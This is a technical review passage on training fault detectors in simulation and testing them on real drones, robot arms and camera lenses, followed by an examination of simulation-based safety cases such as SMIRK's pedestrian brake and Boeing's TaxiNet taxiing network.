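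Injecting very severe faults can also lead engineers to add protection against events that can't happen. That may be acceptable in a tolerance test, which aims to keep the vehicle safe whatever goes wrong. Such faults are harder to justify in training data for a fault detector, which has to recognize faults as they actually appear. A detector trained on sensors that suddenly jump to their maximum may learn nothing about a sensor that drifts by 1% a month.

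## Fault detectors trained in simulation and tested on real machines

A detector's score on simulated faults can't show whether it will recognize real ones. Several teams have therefore trained detectors in simulation and tested them on recordings from real drones and robot arms. Their accuracy ranges from no better than guessing to 99%, depending largely on how each team produced the real faults and what real data it added to training.

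### A drone with one weakened motor

*RflyMAD* (Le, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of drone flight recordings with and without faults. The collection contains 2,566 flights from software-in-the-loop (SIL) simulation, 2,566 from hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) simulation and 497 by real quadcopters.

To test whether simulated flights could replace real ones, the team trained a small neural network to recognize when one of a hovering drone's four motors dropped to 85% of its normal thrust. The network labeled each sample as healthy or faulty based on the drone's velocity, angular velocity, acceleration and orientation. Half of the samples were healthy, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. There were 400 training samples from each source (SIL, HIL and real flight) and 140 test samples each from HIL and real flight.

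| Training samples | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 SIL | Real flights | 63% |
| 400 HIL | Real flights | 55.9% |
| 40 real | Real flights | 45.7% |
| 400 SIL and 40 real | Real flights | 96% |
| 400 HIL and 40 real | Real flights | 95.8% |
| 400 SIL | HIL | 97% |

With 140 test samples, chance can shift a score near 50% by about eight percentage points. The networks trained on HIL data or on 40 real samples were therefore no better than guessing, and the one trained on SIL data was only slightly better.

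The 97% result from SIL to HIL helps locate the source of the gap on real flights. HIL simulation uses a real autopilot, but the team blocked its own sensors and gave it simulated readings. Both set-ups used the same simulated drone and sensors, so the gap must come from these or from how the data were recorded. The simulated samples came from the simulator's exact record of the motion, while the real ones came from the autopilot's log, which contains sensor noise and estimation errors. Simulated flights also produce autopilot logs, and training on those might have removed part of the gap.

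Adding 40 real samples made the simulated data far more useful. Domain adaptation then raised accuracy to 97–99.1%. A network trained only on real data needed about 200 samples to do as well, so Le and colleagues estimate that simulation can replace about 40% of the real training data.

That estimate may be too generous. Every network trained for ten epochs, so a network with only 40 samples received very few updates, and one that has barely begun to learn will score about 50% however good its data are. Adding 400 simulated samples gave the network eleven times as much training. Zeng and colleagues found the same flaw in tests of world models. The 600 real samples also outnumber the 497 real flights in the collection, so some flights must have supplied more than one sample. The team drew the training samples at random, so some of the 40 may have come from the same flights as the test samples.

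The faults in the real flights were also emulated, by modified firmware that multiplied the command to one motor by a factor. The simulator did the same to its simulated motor. The experiment therefore tests how well the simulator reproduces a drone, but not a broken part. A damaged propeller, for example, would also have made the drone vibrate. The collection has 435 flights with propeller faults from each kind of simulation and none from real flight.

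### Broken propellers and healthy flights

In *Simulation-to-reality UAV Fault Diagnosis with Deep Learning*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network on data from a real quadcopter with physically broken propellers. A pilot flew the quadcopter indoors for about two minutes with four healthy propellers, then made four more flights, each with a broken propeller in a different position. The network had to identify which propeller, if any, was broken. With five classes, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The team trained the network on 800 simulated samples per class and tested it on 800 real samples per class.

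With the usual inputs, such as the drone's tilt, turning rates and propeller speeds, the network was right 73% of the time. The team then chose inputs based on the physics of flight. A propeller's thrust is proportional to the square of its speed $\omega$, so for a drone that is turning slowly, the angular acceleration $\dot{p}$ about one axis is approximately

$$I\,\dot{p} = L\,k_F\,(\omega_3^2 - \omega_4^2)$$

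where $I$ is the moment of inertia, $L$ the length of an arm and $k_F$ a constant. Suppose propeller 3 is damaged and produces only 80% of its normal thrust. To keep the drone level, $\omega_3^2$ must now be 25% larger than $\omega_4^2$, so propeller 3 has to spin about 12% faster. The combination of unequal speeds and zero acceleration reveals the damage. With the angular accelerations and squared speeds as inputs, accuracy rose to about 80%.

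The team also corrected the simulator for imbalance. A real drone's centre of gravity is rarely exactly in the middle, so some motors spin faster than others even when nothing is broken. They measured the motors' average speeds in steady flight and adjusted the simulated motors to match.

The largest improvement came from domain adaptation. This usually requires unlabelled data from every class, but flying with broken propellers is dangerous, so the team used only healthy real flights. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the network's internal features for sample $x$, training minimized

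$$\text{classification error} + w\,\left\lVert \bar{\phi}_{healthy}^{\,sim} - \bar{\phi}_{healthy}^{\,real} \right\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the network to classify simulated samples. The second, weighted by $w$, penalizes any difference between the average features of healthy simulated flights and healthy real ones. Accuracy rose to 96%.

This works only if simulation and reality differ in the same way for every fault. For each fault $k$, the method assumes that

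$$\bar{\phi}_k^{\,real} - \bar{\phi}_k^{\,sim} \approx \bar{\phi}_{healthy}^{\,real} - \bar{\phi}_{healthy}^{\,sim}$$

The assumption is reasonable for an off-centre battery, which affects all flights. It fails if the simulator misrepresents the fault itself. For example, if the simulator leaves out the vibration of a broken blade, developers can't detect the omission from healthy flights, which don't contain that vibration. This mismatch falls under $\lambda$, the term in the Ben-David bound that developers can measure only with labelled real faults.

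The paper lists only one set of healthy real samples, the 800 in the test data, so the network may have adapted to some of the samples used to test it. A follow-up study, *DDCNN* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), avoided this risk by using a separate five-minute healthy flight, recorded for adaptation. Its simulator also included a damaged-propeller model that the team had fitted to force measurements.

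The new network classified each sample by how it differed from healthy flight:

$$\phi_d = \tanh\left(\phi(x) - \bar{\phi}_{healthy}\right)$$

In training, the network subtracted the features of healthy simulated samples. In the real tests, it subtracted the average features of the healthy real flight, which cancels any constant offset between simulation and reality.

| Method | Accuracy on real flights | Standard deviation over ten training runs |
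|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.9% | 9.0 points |
| Difference features | 85.5% | 4.5 points |
| Difference features and adaptation | 99.1% | 0.5 points |

The ordinary network received the same kind of inputs as the network that scored about 80% in the earlier study. The follow-up doesn't mention the correction for imbalance. If it was left out, that may explain much of the drop, although the flights and the network's design also differed. Results also varied between training runs, and a developer without data from real faulty flights can't tell which run produced a good detector.

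In both studies, the 4,000 test samples came from only five flights. A network that was right throughout four flights and wrong throughout the fifth would score 80%. There is even less evidence on false alarms, because only one test flight, lasting about two minutes, was healthy. The best result had an error rate of 0.9%. If those errors were spread evenly over the classes, the healthy flight would have produced about seven false alarms. An engineer could ignore isolated alarms, but this would delay the detection of real damage.

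A detector trained on real data from a different drone is a useful comparison for detectors trained in simulation. Torre, Pose and Giribet (2025), in *Propeller Damage Detection*, cut about 10% off one propeller blade and trained a network to recognize the resulting vibration on a 1.5 kg quadcopter. On a 2.1 kg quadcopter with a different frame, motors and propellers, the network classified 95.2% of 456 samples correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The heavier drone's propellers turned more slowly, so its vibration peaked at 57 Hz instead of 83 Hz. Rescaling the frequencies by 57/83 raised accuracy to 99.1%.

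Detecting damage is easier than identifying the broken propeller, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the others. But the network did well by using vibration, which a simulator of thrust and motion may not include. Real data from another machine also has limits. When Torre and colleagues tried to transfer a detector to a six-rotor drone, the detector put every sample in the same class.

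### Robot arms with many kinds of fault

In *FactoryNet*, Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) tested many more kinds of fault on two industrial robot arms, a UR3 and a KUKA KR10. Their own laboratory recordings include 10,662 episodes, each a single run of a task such as moving a part. About 72% contain one of 27 kinds of anomaly. Some anomalies were physical, such as weights bolted to the arm or layers of towels under its base, and others were programmed, such as a gripper that opened too early. The team also simulated 41,744 episodes on five types of arm.

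They measured fault detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If the detector gives each episode a fault score $s$, this is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty episode scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\left[\,s(\text{faulty}) > s(\text{healthy})\,\right]$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A score well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank healthy episodes as more suspicious than faulty ones. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the share of faulty episodes or on the alarm threshold.

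Detectors trained in simulation scored between 0.44 and 0.58 on the real arms. None of the ten combinations of simulated arms and signals differed significantly from guessing. Simulating the same type of arm as the real one didn't help, with scores of 0.49 for the UR3 and 0.50 for the KR10.

A classifier trained only on simulated episodes could still identify which stage of the cycle an arm was in, such as lifting or releasing the part. For the UR3, it was 76% as accurate as the same type of classifier trained on real data, and for the KR10 it was 67% as accurate. Classifiers trained on data from the other real robot did much worse. Petersen and colleagues conclude that simulation captures the structure of a task but not the physics of its faults. Simulators tend to reproduce motion better than forces, but a fault may hardly change the motion, because the robot's controller makes the motors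 push harder to keep the arm close to its planned path. The fault may then show up mainly in the motor current.

The tests' reliance on the position and velocity of the arm's tool probably also explains some of the poor results. Even a detector trained on real UR3 episodes reached only about 0.65 with those signals, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 with motor current and joint position errors, so a detector trained in simulation was unlikely to do well. On the KR10, the comparison is difficult because many faulty episodes ran more slowly than healthy ones, and speed alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78.

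Domain adaptation didn't fix the detectors. In one attempt, a classifier could tell simulated features from real ones perfectly before adaptation, but was right only 52% of the time afterwards. Although the features had become nearly indistinguishable, fault detection barely improved, from 0.501 to 0.519, as one would expect if $\lambda$ is large.

On the KR10, the date of a recording predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it contained a fault, because the team had recorded different faults on different days. A detector trained on these real faults could therefore score well by recognizing the day, so the team tested within single recording sessions. The propeller classifiers trained in simulation avoid most of this problem, even though each class was recorded in a separate flight, because they never trained on labelled real flights with faults.

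### Calibration to a heavier box

The simulator did much better after Petersen and colleagues calibrated it to one fault. In the faulty episodes, the UR3 carried a 1.2 kg box instead of a 0.6 kg one. By a strict definition this isn't a fault, because nothing in the robot is broken. The team gave the simulated boxes the real masses and adjusted the timing of the load change, the controller's compensation for the load and the command delay. They also imitated the irregular timing of the real data logger. The real data consisted of 109 healthy and 99 faulty episodes.

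| Training data | AUROC, motor current | AUROC, joint position error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated simulation | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Calibrated simulation | 0.91–0.98 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Calibrated simulation with realistic logger timing | – | 0.76–0.79 |
| Real episodes | 0.99–1.00 | 0.94 |

An inaccurate simulation of the fault was therefore a large part of the problem. Reproducing the data logger's timing also mattered, even though the logger has nothing to do with the weight of a box. It raised the score for joint position error by 0.09 with a smaller set of simulated episodes and by 0.20 with a larger one.

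However, the team calibrated the simulator with real episodes of the heavier box, including some from the test set. A developer who has those recordings can train on them directly and get a better detector. Calibration would be more useful if it let the simulator produce related faults that nobody has recorded, such as boxes of other weights, but the team didn't test this.

Another of their experiments may be more promising. They fitted a simple linear model of the arm's response to load, using only healthy episodes, and generated training data from it. A detector trained on this data reached 0.90 on real joint position errors. However, a heavier box is an unusually easy case because its main effect follows from its mass. Healthy recordings contain much less information about how a cracked gear would affect the arm.

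The calibration didn't carry over to the KR10, where the simulation-trained detector scored 0.42 at detecting an extra weight on the arm from motor current. A detector trained on real UR3 episodes scored 0.41 on the same test, and only 0.12 when using joint position error. The extra weight shifted the current in opposite directions on the two robots, so what a detector learned about one was misleading for the other.

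### Why simulated data helped the drone but not the robot arm

Petersen and colleagues also added simulated episodes to 200 real ones, and the AUROC fell from 0.686 to 0.583. When they gave the simulated and real data equal weight, the AUROC was 0.681, not significantly better than the 0.676 for real data alone. In RflyMAD, by contrast, adding simulated samples raised accuracy from 45.7% to 96%, even though they outnumbered the real ones ten to one.

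One difference is that the drone network had learned nothing useful from its 40 real samples, so almost any relevant data could help. The 200 real robot episodes were already enough to train a weak detector, which misleading simulated data could make worse. In perception experiments, simulated images also help most when real ones are scarce.

The drone study also used the same fault in simulation and reality, a motor command multiplied by a factor. Le and colleagues' simulated drone only had to respond roughly like the real one, and a few real samples could correct for a constant offset. The robot study simulated six kinds of fault, while the laboratory recordings covered 27 kinds of anomaly. When tested on another session, even detectors trained on real UR3 episodes scored only 0.41 to 0.53 on faults missing from their training data. Even perfectly realistic simulations of faults other than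 those being tested would probably not have helped.

The faults also affected different signals. A drone tips when it loses thrust on one side, and simple mechanics predicts that motion well. But a robot arm's motor current depends on friction, gears and a proprietary controller that the simulator only approximates.

The similarity of the faults is probably the main reason, because calibrating the robot simulator to one fault improved performance by a comparable amount. But the drone network was trained only briefly, which leaves some doubt. A fair comparison would train it on the 40 real samples for 110 epochs instead of ten, to match the amount of training the network with added simulated data received, and would test both on flights not used in training.

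### Faults that are too mild or too dangerous to include

The faults in a dataset are rarely a representative sample of those that could occur. Petersen and colleagues generated 37,500 simulated episodes with faults and discarded 6,072 of them, including 5,138 in which the fault left no measurable trace. They kept a faulty episode only if it showed an effect such as a dropped part, an emergency stop or a peak torque at least 15% above the normal range.

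Discarding simulated faults that change none of the recorded signals is sensible for training data, because labelling those episodes "faulty" would teach the detector to raise alarms on healthy data. But as the team acknowledges, it biases the remaining faults towards those that are easy to detect. For example, a detector that found 95% of the kept faults and none of the discarded ones would detect only about 82% of all the simulated faults.

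The bias differs between faults. On the simulated UR3, all 1,250 episodes in which the gripper dropped the part passed the check, but only 439 of 1,250 passed for motor miscommutation, in which a motor's current is badly timed. An average score over the episodes that passed therefore gives too much weight to dropped parts. The check also depends on the simulator's physics. A real motor with the same defect might vibrate or heat up measurably, but the check would discard the simulated episode because the simulator doesn't model these effects.

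Tests on real machines tend to leave out the most dangerous faults. For *ALFA*, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) recorded 47 flights of a model plane with a two-metre wingspan. They modified its autopilot so that an operator on the ground could cut the engine or freeze a control surface in flight. The engine really did stop, but on a software command, so these are emulated faults. The safety pilot could take over at any time, which immediately restored the engine and controls. Even so, the team left out faults that could easily have destroyed the plane, such as an elevator stuck fully down.

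The RflyMAD dataset contains fewer severe faults in its real flights than in its simulated ones, because crashes are expensive. Developers who combine simulated and real data can check the simulator only against moderate faults, because the real data lacks the most severe faults and the simulated data may lack the mildest.

ALFA also shows how little real data is available. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) calls it the most commonly used dataset of drone anomalies, yet ALFA contains only 23 flights with an engine failure, 14 with stuck control surfaces and ten without a fault. The ALFA paper's abstract mentions 24 control-surface faults, and *UAV-SEAD* repeats this figure, but it appears to include the ten fault-free flights. The recordings contain 13 minutes of flight after a fault, an average of about 21 seconds per faulty flight. Only one flight has a rudder stuck to the left, so a developer can use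 that fault for training or testing but not both.

Researchers often cut the ALFA flights into short pieces. *TGTV* (2026), for example, uses four-second windows that start half a second apart, which yields thousands of samples from 46 labelled flights but adds no independent faults. ALFA also contains only sudden failures of the engine and control surfaces, and Keipour and colleagues note that it lacks sensor faults and gradual deterioration.

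### A simulator running beside the robot

A simulator can also detect faults without training on faulty data. In *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Millard, Timmis and Winfield simulated a healthy robot alongside the real one and compared their positions. If the real robot was too far from its predicted position, the program reported a fault.

The experiment used an e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, in a round arena 80 cm across. A modified control program emulated a partial motor failure by turning the left wheel too slowly, which made the robot gradually veer left. A camera system tracked the robot's position.

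The simulator predicted straight-line motion well, but after about nine seconds the robot neared the wall and turned away. The simulated distance sensors responded only to the distance from the wall, while real ones also respond to the wall's angle. The simulated and real paths therefore drifted apart even when the robot had no fault, causing false alarms.

To limit the drift, the program regularly restarted the simulation from the robot's real position. Restarting every five seconds left too little time for a slow wheel to have a clear effect, and restarting every 15 seconds let too much drift build up. Restarting every ten seconds gave almost perfect results in this test after the team smoothed the output, but the smoothing also delayed detection. The best threshold without false alarms was 57 mm. A healthy robot covers about 26 cm in ten seconds, so the program could detect a fault only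 if it displaced the robot by more than a fifth of that distance.

Millard and colleagues assume that a fault too subtle to distinguish from healthy behaviour is harmless. This may be true for a small robot that avoids walls, but the assumption is riskier for an aircraft, where a crack may not measurably affect the flight path until the part breaks. The best interval also depends on the fault, so an engineer who tunes it for a slow wheel may miss a brief sensor failure. But because the method needs no examples of faults, it can detect ones that nobody has modelled, provided they change the robot's path enough.

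### Generated dirt on camera lenses

Mud or water on a camera lens falls between a fault and a triggering condition, since it comes from outside but changes what the sensor records. A car needs to detect it to clean the lens or to warn the driver of poor visibility, as Tesla's cars do. Few recordings of dirty lenses exist, and the blurred edges of a stain are hard to label by hand.

Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Get Dirty*, generated such images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. In their basic method, the GAN turns a clean image $I$ into a dirty version $I_s$. Another network then estimates how much dirt covers each pixel, giving a mask $m$ with values from 0 (clean) to 1 (covered). A program combines the two images:

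$$\hat{I} = (1 - m)\,I + m\,I_s$$

The clean parts of the image stay unchanged, and the mask serves as the label. The team tested the resulting detectors on 2,000 real images. They collected real images by putting dirt on camera lenses by hand and driving around, so the dirt was real but did not build up naturally.

| Training images | Score on real images |
|---|---|
| 8,000 generated | 47.4% |
| 8,000 real | 74.0% |
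| 8,000 real, plus flipped or contrast-adjusted copies | About 79% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 generated | 91.7% |

The paper reports mean intersection over union across the classes. With two classes, a detector that labelled every pixel as clean would score up to 50%, so the 47.4% from generated images alone may be no better than that.

However, the generated images helped far more than ordinary copies did when each was combined with real images. This comparison is better evidence than the one with real images alone, because both mixtures contained 16,000 images. As with the drone's motor, the artificial data were poor on their own but useful alongside real examples.

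The generator had learned from real dirty images, so it could add familiar kinds of dirt to new street scenes but had no information about types of dirt missing from the original collection. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, later found leakage and imprecise labels in WoodScape, the dataset that Uřičář and colleagues used to train parts of their generator. If the 2,000 test images came from the same collection, all the scores for detectors trained on real images may be too high, including the 74.0%.

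### No tests on field faults

In these experiments, people created the faults deliberately by modifying software, fitting broken propellers, changing a robot's equipment or task, or applying dirt. None of the teams tested a simulation-trained detector on a fault that arose by itself in service, so the experiments can't provide a detection rate for such faults.

Engineers who monitor bridges and buildings have the same difficulty. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025) reviews 68 studies and explains that structures rarely fail in a measurable or repeatable way, so most recordings come from healthy ones. Many older structures also have no recordings from when they were new. Lacking such recordings would be a problem for the propeller method that subtracts healthy features, because an already worn machine can't supply a healthy reference.

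Natural faults can also develop more slowly than the ones in these tests, which either began suddenly or were present for the whole recording. If an engineer regularly updates the healthy reference to allow for aging, a slowly growing fault could become part of the reference and escape detection.

Testing detectors on parts removed during maintenance is a practical intermediate step. Torre and colleagues show photographs of propellers damaged in normal use, but they cut an undamaged propeller for their experiments. Flying naturally damaged propellers on a test drone would show whether a detector recognizes the shapes of real damage, although it wouldn't show how early the detector would have detected it.

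Testing a detector on faults that arise in service would take many flights. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of them, an engineer would need about 30 faults, and the detector would have to find them all. If one flight in 1,000 had a fault, collecting 30 would take about 30,000 flights, and someone would have to inspect the drones independently to find any faults the detector missed.

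## Safety cases built on simulated data

Developers have to decide whether a system is safe enough long before a fleet has collected its first 30 natural faults. They justify the decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain (ODD). They start with a broad claim, such as "this car recognizes pedestrians reliably on rural roads", and divide it into narrower claims until each one can be supported by a test result or an inspection. Outsiders can therefore use a published safety case to trace how much of the argument depends on simulated data.

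### The argument for a simulated emergency brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in the driving simulator Pro-SiVIC. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few rules reject impossible results, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

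The team deliberately kept the operational design domain (ODD) small. It covers single-lane rural roads between green fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, so most of the requirements apply to pedestrians within 80 metres.

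The argument follows AMLAS, a procedure from the University of York that divides the work into six stages and requires 34 documents. The table summarizes the argument's main claims. The last column is an assessment of what each claim would need to apply to a real car.

| Claim | Evidence | What a real car would also need |
|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements are right | A hazard workshop and a formal inspection | Hazards that the simulator doesn't contain |
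| The data are sufficient | An inspection, code reviews and statistics on the dataset | Proof that simulated images resemble real ones |
| The network meets the requirements | Tests on simulated people missing from the training data | Tests on real people |
| The whole system works | 38 simulated scenarios, each repeated with small random changes | Real radar, brakes and roads |

Engineers usually specify data by translating the ODD into a list of attributes and deciding how widely each should vary (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022, *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*). SMIRK has 20 data requirements, which cover whether the data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and no labelled box may be more than 10% too large in any dimension.

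The team's scripts then generated 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue. The figures crossed the road at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, or walked along it. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which the car should not brake.

Even in such a small ODD, the data don't meet every requirement. They are required to include pedestrians who stand still, but the scripts used only speeds of 1 to 4 metres per second. This probably matters little, since SMIRK braked in all three system tests with a stationary pedestrian. The data are also required to include examples of the effects of system failures, but the scripts generated only moving people and shapes, so the safety case contains no evidence about a faulty camera or radar.

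### Results by subgroup

The team trained the network on three adult figures and kept a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker for the final test. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the network ran that test on 208,884 images. Splitting the data by figure is a good protection against leakage. These are the results with and without the monitor:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
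|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the monitor meets all the requirements. For the last row, however, they used a limit of 3% in the test results, while the requirement allows only 1%, so the component fails the requirement as originally worded.

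The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learned to do this on training images, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones less accurately. The monitor rejects an image when the mean squared error between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004.

It did reject every cube and pyramid in the final test, which is why false detections fell so sharply. It also rejected 2,762 correctly detected pedestrians, all within 50 metres. The results for subgroups reveal who they were:

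| Subgroup | Images | Missed by the network alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Road worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Pedestrian touching the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

The road worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses, perhaps because his work clothes look unlike anything in the training data. Each figure appears in about a third of the images within 50 metres, so the component missed the worker in roughly 8% of the images showing him at that range, which is above the 7% limit. The team recalculated the requirements only for children, whom they considered the most difficult subgroup. But nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements don't apply.

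The road worker appeared in four of the 25 system tests with pedestrians, and SMIRK braked at the first opportunity each time, so those tests did not reveal the problem. The problem could be serious in use, because SMIRK never re-evaluates an object that the monitor has rejected, so a single wrong rejection would stop it from braking for that person at all.

SMIRK's designers deliberately accepted more missed pedestrians in exchange for less unnecessary braking. They reasoned in their hazard analysis that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do nothing if the car brakes hard for no reason. This tradeoff is reasonable for a driver-assistance system with an attentive driver but would be dangerous in a driverless car.

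The team ran system tests on 25 of 2,430 possible combinations, chosen so that every pair of values would occur. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them. With more than a second to brake, it should have lost much more speed, and the paper doesn't explain why it didn't. The test still counts as a pass because the requirement is only to start braking.

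### The claim that connects simulation to the road

One claim in the safety case is that the test platform is representative of the platform on which the system will operate. SMIRK satisfies this claim automatically, because the team designed it to operate in Pro-SiVIC and tested it there. For a real car, this would be the hardest claim in the argument to support, and none of the other 200,000 images would help. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they expect the data and deployment stages to change most in a real project.

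"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe", a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, describes images without a pedestrian as a particular weakness of simulated data. Nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless a script puts it there, and almost nothing changes except the clouds and the pedestrian or shape. Training data recorded on real roads would include thousands of mailboxes, bushes and animals without anyone planning it. SMIRK's network had to learn what isn't a pedestrian from empty roads and cylinders, and its monitor has been shown to work only on simple shapes. The simulated radar has a similar limitation, since all five shapes gave the same simplified echo.

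The conclusion about SMIRK may not hold even in another simulator. Its design is based on a pedestrian-warning system that gave different results in the simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC in 189 of 400 cases.

### A network that steers an aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing, and a conventional program steers accordingly. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane using VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for conditions in which a system fails to meet its requirements.

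Boeing did not tell the researchers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they had to find the gaps by testing. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position, which could be up to 8 metres from the centreline and 30 degrees off course. Within ten seconds the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line, and it then had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. If $e(t)$ is its distance from the line, VerifAI scored each run by

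$$\rho = \max_{0 \le t \le 10}\; \min_{t' \ge t}\; \left(1.5 - |e(t')|\right)$$

A positive score is a pass, and a score of −2 means that the aircraft strayed 3.5 metres from the line. This is more useful than a pass or fail result, because a search program can use the score to measure whether it is getting closer to a failure.

TaxiNet passed only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. It did well in the late morning but consistently badly in the dim light of early morning. At 8 a.m. it did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under a clear sky. It also veered completely off the runway at an intersection where the crossing runway hid the painted lines.

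The poor results on clear afternoons were surprising, because the images were bright and sharp. However, the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When the researchers repeated the test with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the erratic results disappeared. This is strong evidence that the shadow was the cause, and nobody could run the same experiment on a real airfield. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position, every failed run they repeated passed, so the network was at fault and not the steering program.

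Next they trained new networks of the same design on equally many simulated images, chosen in three ways:

| Training images | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Varied training images alone removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. Extra images of the crossing improved performance there, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres, and the network got worse on the rest of the runway.

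Adding rare cases to an existing dataset was less successful. The researchers further trained the network trained on random conditions, using 20% more images. More random images raised its pass rate from 82% to 85%, images resembling its known failures left it at 82%, and images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%. Patching each failure with simulated examples can therefore make the whole system worse, so a developer needs to repeat all the tests after every patch.

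The best network's 14% failure rate does not predict how often it would fail in real taxiing, because the test included extreme starting positions. The improvement is also specific to X-Plane, which supplied both the new training images and the tests. For instance, if X-Plane draws shadows with sharper edges than real ones, the retrained network may have learned to ignore simulated shadows but not real ones.

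### Tests on a real aircraft

Fremont and colleagues report no flights or taxi runs with a real aircraft. Boeing (2025) later tested an automatic taxiing system on a single-engine Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California, with pilots and engineers on board. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the demonstrations used machine learning and were part of a joint project with EASA. Boeing says that in this project a learned component detects and classifies objects and markings, and a separate control system steers and brakes under a pilot's supervision.

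The tests show that Boeing was willing to run such a system on a real aircraft with pilots ready to take over, but they can't confirm the simulated findings about shadows and clouds. Boeing's account doesn't identify the system as TaxiNet or give error rates. Part of the test was also simulated, because the airfield was quieter than a commercial airport and the team recreated normal airport activity digitally.

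### Monitors and safe states

A safety case can depend less on training data if something else catches the network's errors. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a demonstration by Collins Aerospace, which says it built the demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform. The engineers deliberately trained a network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. Three conventional programs estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, from the painted line and from its accelerations. If the most trustworthy estimate showed the aircraft drifting away from the line, the system slowed or stopped it.

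The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitors, which engineers can verify by established methods, and gaps in the training data mostly cause delays rather than danger. Cofer notes that a monitor and its backup may be as hard to verify as the network. The slides show examples of successful interventions but give no figures for how often the monitors failed or stopped the aircraft needlessly.

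The right reaction to something unfamiliar depends on the vehicle. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a simulated self-parking car from the supplier Denso. Its detector usually failed to recognize animals, which were missing from its simulated training data. A monitor compared the detector's output with separate estimates of depth and motion, and triggered a stop when they were inconsistent. An unnecessary stop does little harm because the car drives at no more than 2.8 metres per second and can stop within about 60 centimetres. SMIRK's monitor instead prevents braking when an object looks unfamiliar.

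Esen and Liao suggest recording such cases and adding animals to the next training set. This reveals a previously unknown gap in the training data, but only if the monitor detects it, and they tested the monitor in simulation too.

### Metros and branch lines

SMIRK's team could list everything in its operating domain because they had chosen the domain themselves. Few real systems allow this. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) railway study by Wild and colleagues contrasts closed metro systems with open surroundings, and suggests how fully a real operator could list its domain.

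A metro runs in tunnels or behind barriers, so its operator can list the stations, signals and track sections and control who enters. An inspector can then compare the simulated tests with the real line to check whether they cover the operating domain. On a branch line with level crossings, no list of what a train may encounter is complete, because anyone can drive, walk or move livestock across the track.

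Wild and colleagues propose treating the two parts of such a line differently. A train with a driver first records the route with cameras, lidar and radar. Software turns the recording into a three-dimensional model and divides the line into situations such as open track, stations and crossings. Engineers then use a hazard analysis to add moving road users and other trains, so that the simulated train is certain to meet the dangerous situations missing from the recording.

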